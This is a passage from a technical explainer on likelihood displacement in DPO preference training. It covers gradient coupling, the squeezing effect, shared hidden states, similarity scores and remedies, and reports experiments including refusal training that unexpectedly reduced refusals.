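$$K = \begin{pmatrix} \|a\|^2 & a\cdot b \\ a\cdot b & \|b\|^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the inner product $a\cdot b$ is zero and both gradients have length 1, the equations reduce to the two-variable model in log-probabilities, in which the preferred answer always gains and the rejected one always loses. The equations with coupling, like the general formula, hold for one small step. Following a whole run would require knowing how the three kernel entries change.

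### Three possible outcomes

The direction each answer moves depends on how the inner product compares with the two squared lengths. Ignoring ties, there are three cases.

| Size of $a\cdot b$ | Preferred log-probability | Rejected log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Above $\lVert a\rVert^2$, below $\lVert b\rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| Above $\lVert b\rVert^2$, below $\lVert a\rVert^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

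The preferred answer cannot fall while the rejected one rises. That would require the inner product $a\cdot b$ to exceed both squared lengths, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most $\|a\|\,\|b\|$, which cannot exceed the larger squared length.

The margin grows in all three cases. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\Delta m \approx C\,(\|a\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot b + \|b\|^2) = C\,\|a-b\|^2 \ge 0,$$

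and this is zero only when the two gradients are identical. A small enough step therefore improves the loss on the pair even if it makes the preferred answer less likely.

Suppose the squared lengths are 1 and 4, the inner product is 1.5 and $C = 0.1$. The preferred log-probability changes by $0.1 \times (1 - 1.5) = -0.05$ and the rejected one by $0.1 \times (1.5 - 4) = -0.25$, so the margin grows by 0.20. The preferred answer's probability falls by about 5% and the rejected answer's by about 22%. Without the coupling, the log-probabilities would have changed by +0.10 and −0.40.

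The guarantee covers only the difference between the log-probabilities. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang et al., 2025) states that a DPO step never narrows the gap between the probabilities themselves, but it can when the inner product is positive. If the preferred answer in the example has probability 0.6 and the rejected one 0.1, their probabilities fall by about 0.029 and 0.022 respectively, so the gap shrinks.

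In terms of the cosine of the angle between the gradients, $\rho = a\cdot b / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$, the preferred answer falls when $\rho > \|a\|/\|b\|$, and the rejected answer rises when $\rho > \|b\|/\|a\|$. If the gradients are equally long, neither can happen, and strong coupling only slows the answers' separation. But with a cosine of 0.9, both answers fall if the rejected answer's gradient is more than about 11% longer than the preferred one's. Since longer answers often have longer gradients, a rejected answer that is only modestly longer than the preferred one could be enough to make both fall.

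### Measurements on language models

Yuan and colleagues ran DPO on two instruction-tuned models, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, using a dataset of summaries that people had compared in pairs. They trained with LoRA and skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning. Both margins grew. With Mistral, however, both log-probabilities trended upwards, especially late in training, and with Llama-3 both trended downwards. The two-variable model in log-probabilities gets one answer wrong in each run. (A later passage of the paper says that DPO tends to lower both, which fits only the Llama-3 run.)

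The cosine between the two gradients was roughly 0.8 to 0.9 in both models, and was similar under eight other preference losses. This is strong coupling, but the cosine alone cannot explain why the answers' log-probabilities rose in one model and fell in the other. The direction depends on which gradient was longer, and the paper plots the cosines but not the lengths. The log-probabilities are also averages over evaluation pairs, so they include the effect of training on other prompts, which the equations for a single pair leave out.

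For a closer comparison, Jian and colleagues tracked $\|a\|^2 - a\cdot b$ and $a\cdot b - \|b\|^2$ alongside the log-probabilities in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The preferred answer's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. The preferred answer's term started positive and turned negative, and the rejected answer's term stayed negative. The equations thus gave the right directions, including the reversal, which no model with a fixed kernel that is diagonal in the log-probabilities could produce. They could do this because the researchers kept measuring the gradients throughout training, and nobody had predicted the reversal from the starting values.

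Papers more often report that both probabilities fall. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers when describing DPO's tendency to drive both towards zero, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that both can fall in Pythia-410M, a small model, when DPO follows supervised fine-tuning. The same loss can also raise both, as it did in the Mistral run.

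### Why similar wording raises the inner product

An answer's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the inner product $a\cdot b$ is a sum with one term for each pair of a token in the preferred answer and a token in the rejected one. If the answers share most of their words, many of these terms are large and positive.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with a task that asks for the sentiment of a statement. The answers were either the single words "positive" and "negative", short sentences containing those words, or longer sentences that also ended with "based on my judgement". The preferred answer's log-probability rose for single words but fell for sentences, and it fell further for the longer ones. The cosine between the gradients quickly became negative for single words. It was positive for sentences, and higher for the longer ones.

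The same pattern appeared within one pair of long answers. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while those for some of the identical words had cosines close to 1. The gradients for the words that differ therefore push in the intended direction, but those for the shared words can outweigh them.

To see why the contrasting words separate, consider single-token answers in a network where only the last layer can change. This layer computes the logits from a vector $h$, the hidden state. If the model gives equal probability to $M$ tokens, including both answers, Yuan and colleagues show that

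$$a\cdot b = -\frac{\|h\|^2}{M}, \qquad \|a\|^2 = \|b\|^2 = \frac{M-1}{M}\|h\|^2.$$

The inner product is negative because raising one token's logit lowers the other's probability. With $h$ frozen, every logit has its own parameters, so the model is equivalent to the free-logit model with its learning rate multiplied by $\|h\|^2$. The result therefore does not depend on the probabilities being equal.

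Shared words after the first difference follow different text in the two answers, so the model gives them different probabilities. Suppose the next shared word has probability 0.9 in the preferred answer and 0.6 in the rejected one, and there is only one alternative word. The gradients of the shared word's log-probability with respect to the two logits are $(0.1, -0.1)$ and $(0.4, -0.4)$. If the same two logits are used for both answers, DPO changes them by $C(-0.3, 0.3)$. The word's log-probability then falls by $0.06C$ in the preferred answer and by $0.24C$ in the rejected one, which widens the margin because the rejected answer loses more.

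Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this for answers that differ in one token, using a simplified model with separate logits at each position. The log-probabilities of tokens before the difference do not change. The preferred token at the difference gains as much log-probability as in the free-logit model, which is $C$ if the two contrasting tokens are equally likely. Each later token loses some, so a long enough ending lowers the log-probability of the whole answer. With the numbers above, 17 shared words after the difference would be enough to do this.

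The proof assumes that the shared words are at least as likely after the preferred token as after the rejected one. This assumption comes from *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024), which found that the preferred answer's log-probability can fall during DPO when the answers in each pair are nearly identical. If the shared words are instead more likely after the rejected token, then by the same argument DPO makes them more likely in the preferred answer.

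The preferred answer can also become less likely when the two answers differ only in their last token. The shared tokens have identical contexts, so their gradients cancel in $a - b$ and the loss doesn't directly change their probabilities. But because the network uses the same parameters for every token, the update for the last token can still change the probabilities of the earlier ones. A long shared opening exposes more tokens to this side effect, which can lower the probability of the whole preferred answer.

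Razin and colleagues dispute that shared wording is needed at all. In their single-token runs, which used three larger models, the preferred token's probability fell every time. Their analysis treats the hidden state $h$ as trainable, which gives the two tokens something to share. Let $W_i$ be the last layer's weights for token $i$ and $\bar W$ the average of these weights over all tokens, weighted by probability. The gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to $h$ then have the inner product

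$$(W_w - \bar W)\cdot(W_l - \bar W).$$

This term is positive when the two tokens' weights differ from the average in similar ways, as they might for "No" and "Never", and it can outweigh the negative term from the last layer. The rise in GPT-2's single-word version is therefore a result for that model and task, and need not occur for all single-token answers.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues propose a similarity score built from hidden states. If $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the hidden states used to predict each answer's tokens, the score is

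$$S_w\cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2.$$

The score has the same form as the preferred answer's equation with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in that answer's probability. In two preference datasets, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to this fall, while measures based on the answers' tokens did not. Similar wording seems to matter mainly because it tends to produce similar hidden states, but different wording can produce them too.

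### Losses that push the answers unequally

Many alternatives to DPO apply pushes of different sizes. If a loss pushes the preferred log-probability up with force $d_w$ and the rejected one down with force $d_l$, the changes become

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx \eta\,(d_w\|a\|^2 - d_l\, a\cdot b), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx \eta\,(d_w\, a\cdot b - d_l\|b\|^2).$$

When the inner product is positive, the preferred answer rises and the rejected one falls if

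$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|^2} < \frac{d_w}{d_l} < \frac{\|b\|^2}{a\cdot b}.$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. In the numerical example, it runs from 1.5 to about 2.67. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below the band, so the probabilities of both answers fall. A ratio above 2.67 would make both rise. The band narrows as the cosine between the gradients approaches 1, so the ratio must be set more precisely.

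Adding a supervised term that rewards the preferred answer independently of the rejected one is one way to raise the ratio. In the summarization experiments, Yuan and colleagues tried four losses with such a term (CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPOP), and all four raised the preferred answer's log-probability. DPOP, which comes from Pal and colleagues, adds its term only when the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. SPPO, which pushes each answer towards its own target, also has a ratio above 1. With Mistral, it raised the preferred answer's log-probability and lowered the rejected one's.

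However, a supervised term can overshoot. Chen and colleagues found that CPO often took the ratio to the top of the band or beyond it, and the rejected answer's probability rose along with the preferred one's. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also used a supervised term, and its results were much better balanced. The preferred answer's reward (its scaled log-probability relative to the reference model) stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while the rejected answer's fell to −14.2. The equations predict this near the bottom of the band, where the preferred answer's probability stays constant. But the paper did not include a comparison run without the supervised term, so the term's contribution is unknown.

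Under SimPO's length normalization, $d_w/d_l$ equals the rejected answer's length divided by the preferred answer's length. If gradients grow in proportion to answer length, this ratio falls in the middle of the band. If they don't, SimPO can still raise or lower the probabilities of both answers together, and Yuan and colleagues note that it does not guarantee an increase in the preferred answer's probability.

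*ACPO* (2026) constrains the preferred and rejected answers asymmetrically in models that handle both images and text. Under ordinary DPO, the preferred answer's reward rose early and then fell to about +2, while the rejected answer's fell to −25. Under ACPO, the rewards ended at about +10 and −20, a slightly larger margin. The paper calls the fall in the preferred answer's reward under DPO likelihood displacement, but a reward of +2 means that the answer had lost part of its earlier gain and was still more likely than under the reference model.

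### Normalized gradients and token masks

In an earlier version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues suggested two remedies. Normalized Preference Optimization divides each gradient by its length before subtracting, so the step becomes $C(a/\|a\| - b/\|b\|)$ and the log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta\log\pi_w \approx C\,\|a\|\,(1-\rho), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_l \approx -C\,\|b\|\,(1-\rho).$$

To first order, the preferred answer never falls and the rejected one never rises, because $\rho$ cannot exceed 1. In the numerical example, they change by +0.025 and −0.05, so the margin grows by 0.075 instead of 0.20. A larger learning rate could make up the difference.

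The second proposal, Sparse Preference Optimization, uses masks to restrict the loss to some of the tokens. If the masks keep contrasting words such as "positive" and "negative" and drop the shared ones, making the shared words less likely no longer lowers the loss. But the probabilities of the dropped words still depend on the same parameters, so the update can change them anyway, and Razin and colleagues' single-token results show that even the contrasting words can both become less likely. The conference version of the paper omits both proposals.

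Chen and colleagues later tested a closely related method called reward calibration, which rescales the two pushes so that $d_w/d_l$ approaches $\|b\|/\|a\|$, the same ratio that normalized gradients produce. This ratio is the centre of the band on a logarithmic scale, so it leaves the most room for fluctuations in either direction. In the example, calibration would multiply the preferred push by $\sqrt2$ and divide the rejected one by $\sqrt2$. To save computation, the method estimates the gradient lengths from the last trainable layers and averages the ratios over recent steps.

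In models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, training with calibration more often raised or preserved the probability of the preferred answer while lowering that of the rejected one. The results did not match the theory perfectly, and Chen and colleagues use their equations to predict directions of change rather than exact paths. They trained with AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, so a band computed from plain gradients is only approximate.

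Calibration raised benchmark scores most when the original run had gone badly. For Mistral 7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 and that of another loss, DDRO, from 16.5 to 36.3. The other five losses scored about 36 with or without it. The uncalibrated DPO and DDRO models had identical scores on three of the benchmarks, including 22.70 on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would score about 25. This suggests a basic failure in the models or their evaluations, so the large gains are weak evidence of how calibration affects runs that already work. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose DPO run had not failed, calibration raised the average from 44.80 to 45.28.

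## Which other answers gain or lose probability

When DPO makes both answers in a pair less likely, other answers must gain the freed probability, but the DPO loss does not determine which ones. Halving both probabilities leaves their ratio, and therefore the loss, unchanged, whichever answers gain. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a model minimizes the DPO loss, it still does after the probabilities of all the answers in the preference data for a prompt are scaled down by a common factor and the remainder is given to any other answers.

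Razin and colleagues introduced the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the preferred answers' average log-probability while the preference loss improves. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, if the preferred answer is "Yes", moving probability to "yes" is harmless, but moving the same amount to "No" makes the model give the wrong answer. A plot of the preferred and rejected probabilities can look identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires tracking the other answers too.

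Two main accounts explain where the probability goes. Ren and Sutherland attribute the shift to the softmax, and Razin and colleagues attribute it to the hidden state that all tokens share.

### The squeezing effect

Consider a free-logit model with several options, and use gradient descent to lower the log-probability of one of them, $y$. A step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i \quad (i \ne y).$$

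Every other logit rises in proportion to its option's current probability, so the most likely of these other options rises the most. The table shows the effect on four options when $\eta = 1$. Its last column shows a DPO step with $C = 1$, in which B is the preferred answer and D the rejected one.

| Option | Start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A | After preferring B to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
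| A | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.886 | 0.821 |
| B | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.069 | 0.149 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.027 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

Pushing down D's probability raises A's by about 0.057, although D started at only 0.01. Most of the gain comes from B and C, which lose more than half their probability even though the loss function does not target them. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

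They prove that the option under pressure always loses probability and that the likeliest of the others always gains. What happens to the rest depends on the starting distribution. For a small step, option $i$ gains if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y .$$

When the step pushes down D, the right-hand side is about 0.80. Only A's probability exceeds that, so only A gains. When the step pushes down A, the right-hand side is negative and all the other options gain. If all options are equally likely at the start, the right-hand side is zero and the other options gain equally. Squeezing is therefore strongest when the model is confident and the rejected option is unlikely before the step.

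Ren and Sutherland also simulated a classifier with 50 options and a fixed set of random features. Pushing down the most probable option moved probability to the other plausible ones. Pushing down an option with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the most probable option and lowered everything else, including the options that had gained in the first case. The effect was more obvious with 1,000 options. Squeezing should be strong in language models, because they usually have tens of thousands of possible tokens and give most of the probability to a few of them.

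Training against an answer $y$ shifts probability among the other answers even when $y$ is already unlikely, because $p_y$ hardly affects how much their logits rise. Under DPO, however, the weight on each pair shrinks as its margin grows, so this effect weakens once the model has separated the two answers.

### What the preferred answer's push cancels

The calculation so far covers only half of a DPO step. The other half pushes the preferred answer up, and for the first token it cancels the squeeze exactly. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the model has a single probability vector $p$ for their first tokens. Write $e_w$ and $e_l$ for the vectors with a one at the preferred and rejected token and zeros elsewhere. The two pushes change the logits by

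$$C(e_w - p) - C(e_l - p) = C(e_w - e_l).$$

The vector $p$, which caused the squeeze, cancels. The logits of the other tokens don't change, so their probabilities all change by the same percentage. In the last column of the table, A and C both lose about 9%, and B more than doubles. If the answers begin with the same tokens, $p$ also cancels at the first token where they differ.

After that token, the answers give the model different text to continue. Let $p^+$ and $h^+$ be the probabilities and hidden state at some position in the preferred answer, and $p^-$ and $h^-$ those at a position in the rejected answer. If only the last layer can change, the two pushes together change the logits at a third position, with hidden state $h$, by

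$$C\,\big[(h^+\!\cdot h)(e_w - p^+) - (h^-\!\cdot h)(e_l - p^-)\big].$$

The squeezing term is now $(h^-\!\cdot h)\,p^- - (h^+\!\cdot h)\,p^+$. It vanishes if the hidden states and probabilities match, as they do for the first token, but is generally nonzero otherwise. At positions inside the rejected answer, $h$ equals $h^-$ and squeezing is usually close to full strength. Inside the preferred answer, the second term, which opposes squeezing, usually dominates. Squeezing can lower the preferred answer's probability only if the update on the rejected answer affects those positions strongly enough through the shared weights.

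Razin and colleagues object on these grounds to squeezing as an explanation of likelihood displacement. Ren and Sutherland derived the effect for single tokens with fixed features, where the preferred token can never become less likely. They accept that the pushes cancel when the contexts are identical, but maintain that squeezing still dominates when the contexts differ. They leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work. For long answers, their explanation is thus a hypothesis supported mostly by experiments.

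### The rise in the greedy log-probability

Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on four Pythia models and two Qwen1.5 models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked answers outside the training pair, such as paraphrases of the pair's two answers, preferred answers to other prompts, unrelated sentences and shuffled words.

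The margin between the preferred and rejected answers grew throughout training. The preferred answer's probability often rose slightly at first, then fell. The rejected answer fell fastest, followed by its paraphrases, then paraphrases of the preferred answer, and finally the preferred answer itself. Coupling would predict this order for the paraphrases.

Unrelated sentences and shuffled words also became less likely, which coupling to the pair does not easily explain. Their probabilities fell much faster than during supervised fine-tuning at the same learning rate. Nearly everything the researchers tracked was losing probability, so they looked for what was gaining it.

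The researchers found that the model's most probable tokens gained probability. At each position in the preferred answer, they took the model's most probable next token, then added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. When they instead trained directly on the preferred answer with supervised fine-tuning, that answer's log-probability rose from −130 to −90.

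This greedy total measures the model's confidence, not the probability of any one answer. Each token in it is the most probable one after the preferred answer's text up to that position, so the tokens need not form a sentence, and one token can replace another as probabilities change. The total shows that probability became more concentrated at each position, as squeezing predicts, but it doesn't identify a whole answer that gained probability.

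The measurements were taken at positions inside the preferred answer, where the loss pushes up the probability of the preferred token. Squeezing can be responsible only if the pushes against rejected answers spread to these positions from other contexts and outweighed the local push. Ren and Sutherland did not measure the two contributions separately.

Another result fits the theory better. The researchers ran zero, one or ten passes of supervised fine-tuning before DPO, and the tracked answers lost probability faster during DPO when there had been more passes. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers makes a model more confident and usually leaves the rejected answers less likely. In the four-option example, both effects strengthen the squeeze.

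### Training on the rejected answers first

If pushing down unlikely answers causes the damage, one possible fix is to make the rejected answers more likely before DPO starts. Ren and Sutherland tried this by including both the preferred and the rejected answers in the supervised stage, then running DPO as usual. Teaching a model answers it should avoid is less of a problem than it seems, because DPO can easily lower their probability again and many of them are reasonable replies anyway.

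During the DPO stage, the other answers lost probability more slowly than in the standard procedure. The greedy total fell at first, when the rejected tokens were among the model's most probable tokens, and ended well below the total in the standard run.

To see whether the answers improved, the researchers trained Qwen1.5-1.8B both ways and generated replies to 1,000 test questions. Two other language models judged which reply was better. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the model that had also trained on rejected answers.

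| Passes of DPO | Judge: GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judge: Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The new model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected, and better after it, though the judges disagreed about how much better. The change also doubled the number of examples in the supervised stage, which may account for some of the gain. The comparison left out degenerate replies, such as ones that repeat a phrase over and over. Squeezing should make these more common, since models often repeat themselves when their most likely tokens become too likely. Ren and Sutherland report that the new procedure produced fewer of them, so the win rates may understate its benefit.

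### How a shared hidden state moves other tokens

The squeezing calculation holds the hidden state fixed, but Razin and colleagues let it change. They use the unconstrained features model, whose only trainable parameters are the last layer's vector for each token and a hidden state for each possible preceding text. The model omits the rest of the network, which would normally compute those hidden states.

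Take a pair of single-token answers. The logit of token $i$ is $W_i \cdot h$, where $W_i$ is its vector. The loss rewards a larger difference between the preferred and rejected logits, which is $(W_w - W_l)\cdot h$, so a DPO step moves the hidden state by $C(W_w - W_l)$. This changes the logit of every token:

$$\Delta z_i = C\,W_i\cdot(W_w - W_l).$$

The step also changes the two tokens' own vectors, which adds $C\|h\|^2$ to the preferred logit and subtracts the same amount from the rejected one. In total, the preferred logit changes by

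$$\Delta z_w = C\,\big(\|W_w\|^2 - W_w\cdot W_l + \|h\|^2\big).$$

The inner product of the two token vectors has a minus sign. Moving the hidden state away from the rejected token's vector also moves it away from anything similar, including the preferred token's vector. After subtracting the probability-weighted average logit change, as the softmax requires, the change in log-probability is

$$\Delta\log p_w \approx C\Big[m - (1-p_w+p_l)\,W_w\cdot W_l - \sum_{i\ne w,l} p_i\,W_i\cdot(W_w-W_l)\Big],$$

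where $m$ collects the squared lengths of the vectors and is never negative. The last term contains the competition from other tokens. Those whose vectors point most strongly along $W_w - W_l$ gain the most, and the likelier they already are, the more they take from the preferred token.

A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could favour "Yes". Suppose the first coordinate represents how negative a token is, with $W_{\text{No}} = (1,1)$, $W_{\text{Never}} = (2,1)$ and $W_{\text{Yes}} = (-1,1)$. Training moves the hidden state along $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}} = (-1, 0)$, toward less negative tokens.

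Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.6 for "No", 0.1 for "Never" and 0.3 for "Yes", with $\|h\|^2 = 0.5$. The logits then change by $-0.5C$, $-2.5C$ and $+C$ respectively, and the log-probabilities by $-0.25C$, $-2.25C$ and $+1.25C$. The loss falls because the margin between "No" and "Never" grows by $2C$, but both answers lose probability to "Yes". If $\|h\|^2$ were above 1, "No" would have gained probability.

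In real models, the direction $W_w - W_l$ can have little to do with the preferred token's meaning. Razin and colleagues split it into a part parallel to the preferred token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for every model and pair of tokens they examined. Since directions among token vectors often correspond to differences in meaning, the tokens that gain probability may be unrelated to the preferred answer, or even mean the opposite.

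### Training on a single prompt

Razin and colleagues' single-prompt runs used OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, with prompts that ask whether the model would make a given statement. Each run took 100 steps of DPO after a short supervised stage. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during a run, averaged over the runs, and some of the tokens that gained probability.

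| Model | Preferred / rejected | Largest fall in preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", another "No" token |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
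| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Probability shifted to harmless variants of the preferred token, often the same word with a space before it, when the two answers had opposite meanings, but some of it shifted to tokens with a different or opposite meaning when the answers were similar. This matches the theory, since subtracting similar vectors removes much of what they have in common. The preferred token's probability also fell in models that skipped the supervised stage and in models trained with IPO, another preference loss, although a few of those falls were as small as 0.01.

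These figures measure the worst moment of each run. The paper's appendix gives milder results for the end of each run. In four of the six rows, the preferred token was among the three tokens whose probability had risen most between the start of training and step 100. For example, "Sure" in Llama-3-8B ended 0.86 above its starting probability. These four cases would not count as likelihood displacement under the paper's definition, which compares the end of training with the beginning, but their temporary falls still contradict the free-logit model.

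Harmful gains could also be brief. In the OLMo runs that trained the model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25, the largest gain was 0.90, for "no" with a space before it. Whether the displacement was benign or harmful therefore depended on when training stopped.

### A similarity score for longer answers

For longer answers, the hidden states matter more than the token vectors. In the last layer, each token's gradient is the prediction error at that token multiplied by the hidden state there. The inner product of two answers' gradients in this layer therefore sums over every pair of tokens, one from each answer. Each pair contributes the inner product of its hidden states, weighted by how well its prediction errors agree.

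These weights can be negative, but over 69% of them were positive on average across three models and two datasets. Razin and colleagues set them all to 1, which gives the similarity score from the discussion of shared wording. They call it the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Computing it takes one pass of the data through the model and no gradients.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and trained separate models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest. Training on sets with higher scores lowered the probability of the preferred answers more, while training on the lowest-scoring sets raised it.

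They repeated the experiment with two other measures of similarity: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and the inner product of the two answers' final hidden states. Neither measure identified the harmful pairs, and the preferred answers gained probability in almost every set. Edit distance seems to be of little use in ordinary datasets, where few pairs are nearly identical, although Pal and colleagues' results on nearly identical answers had made it seem promising.

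The score depends partly on answer length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between the hidden states of different answers in UltraFeedback were positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one. This is not necessarily a flaw, because a longer rejected answer can itself help lower the probability of both answers.

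The theory behind the score is itself a simplified model. It treats the hidden states as free parameters, so each can change without affecting the others, whereas in a real network the same weights produce them all. In effect, it is the free-logit model applied one layer earlier. It also gives only the rate of change at one moment, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. Yet the score worked on real networks with billions of parameters, perhaps partly because ranking pairs is easier than predicting how far each answer will move. The ranking holds as long as the omitted layers mostly couple the same pairs that the last layer does.

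### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The most serious case of harmful displacement arose when Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct safer. Both models already refused most unsafe requests, and the researchers used DPO to train them to refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, the model wrote two answers. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both answers had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

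The models already refused so often that both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. After one pass of DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For some prompts where both answers had been refusals before training, the trained models gave a harmful answer.

This resembles the "No" and "Never" experiment. In most pairs, both answers were refusals and the model was trained to prefer one. Lowering the probability of the other lowered the probability of refusals in general. Other pairs contained two harmful answers, and training on either kind of pair alone lowered refusal rates as the full data had.

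The length-normalized CHES score tended to be higher for pairs of same-type answers than for mixed pairs. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rates. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised the refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more lowered the refusal rates again.

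Only about 18 pairs make up 5% of the training set, fewer than the batch size of 32, so the filtered run involved much less training as well as better data. Less training cannot be the whole explanation, because it would have left the refusal rates near their starting values, and they rose. But the experiment did not include a run on 18 random pairs, which would have shown how much the choice of pairs contributed.

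The learning rate probably made the original fall larger. For each dataset, Razin and colleagues chose from five learning rates, using the highest at which training remained stable. They also trained on pairs of answers from other models, in which human raters had labelled one answer as a refusal and the other as not a refusal. Training on these pairs caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals, but the highest stable rate was five times lower, so the data cannot explain all of the difference.

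They do not claim that DPO usually has such effects. Developers have often used DPO to improve how models follow instructions, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. Most requests have many good answers, so probability lost by one can go to another. In mathematics, few answers are correct, so almost any displacement does harm. *Smaug* and several other papers have found that DPO can worsen performance on mathematics and reasoning.

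### Later work on similarity, filtering and sampling

Researchers widely agree that pairs of similar answers contribute to displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, however, that the papers making this claim measure similarity with different metrics. Edit distance and CHES scores can pick out different pairs, so researchers may agree less than it seems.

Researchers also disagree about what to do with the troublesome pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm* adds to existing methods a separate one for pairs with small margins, which does not use gradients. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs or those that cause displacement. Its method, MixDPO, controls the order in which the model sees the pairs. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, MixDPO consistently beat DPOP and DPO with an added supervised term. Some of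 these pairs seem to contain useful information that filtering would discard. This need not conflict with the refusal experiment, where most pairs offered a choice between two refusals and so contained little information about when to refuse.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) examines why DPO improves a model's answers despite displacement. It finds that displacement is concentrated on outlier tokens, and traces it to the lack of normalization in DPO's implicit reward, the scaled log-probability relative to the reference model. If a few outlier tokens account for most of the fall in a long answer's log-probability, the model's usual choice of words may hardly change, and the size of the fall would be a poor measure of how much worse the answers have become.

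The source of the answers affects the two mechanisms differently. Many preference datasets contain answers written by people or other models, and the model being trained may assign these answers very low probability. Ren and Sutherland argue that sampling answers from the model itself reduces squeezing, because the rejected answers are then ones it is likely to produce. In the four-option example, this corresponds to lowering the probability of A instead of D.

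But two answers from the same model may be alike. The refusal experiment used the model's own answers, and their similarity led to a large fall in refusals. Sampling from the model can therefore weaken the squeezing effect while strengthening the effect of shared hidden states. It might be safer to sample several answers and pair ones that clearly differ in quality.

Kim and colleagues also favour repeatedly sampling new answers as the model improves, because they argue that DPO learns nothing directly about answers missing from its data. In their analysis of a training step, an answer becomes more likely if it wins more comparisons in the data than the model predicts, and answers missing from the data keep the same probability. The analysis leaves out the effect that training on one answer can have on others. In their experiments, one step on a single pair made the preferred answer more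 likely and the rejected one less likely, and hardly changed most others, as predicted, but an answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. After one step on a whole set of pairs, many of the preferred answers became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to similarities in meaning, which cause a step on one pair to change the probabilities of answers in other pairs.

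## How training on one prompt changes answers to others

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a training step on one prompt also changes its answers to others. The tangent kernel has entries for these effects between prompts, but a plot of one preference pair omits them.

### Handwritten digits

In Ren and Sutherland's digit classifier, training on images of a 4 affects the answers for images of a 9, and vice versa. Over many steps these effects accumulate, and the network gives "9" an unusually high probability on images of a 4. The same happens with other digits that look alike, such as 3 and 5, or 5 and 8.

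The last layer alone is enough to produce this pattern. If only its weights can change, a cross-entropy step on an input with features $h_u$, label $y$ and predicted probabilities $p_u$ changes the logits of another input, with features $h_o$, by

$$\Delta z(x_o) = \eta\,(h_o\cdot h_u)\,(e_y - p_u).$$

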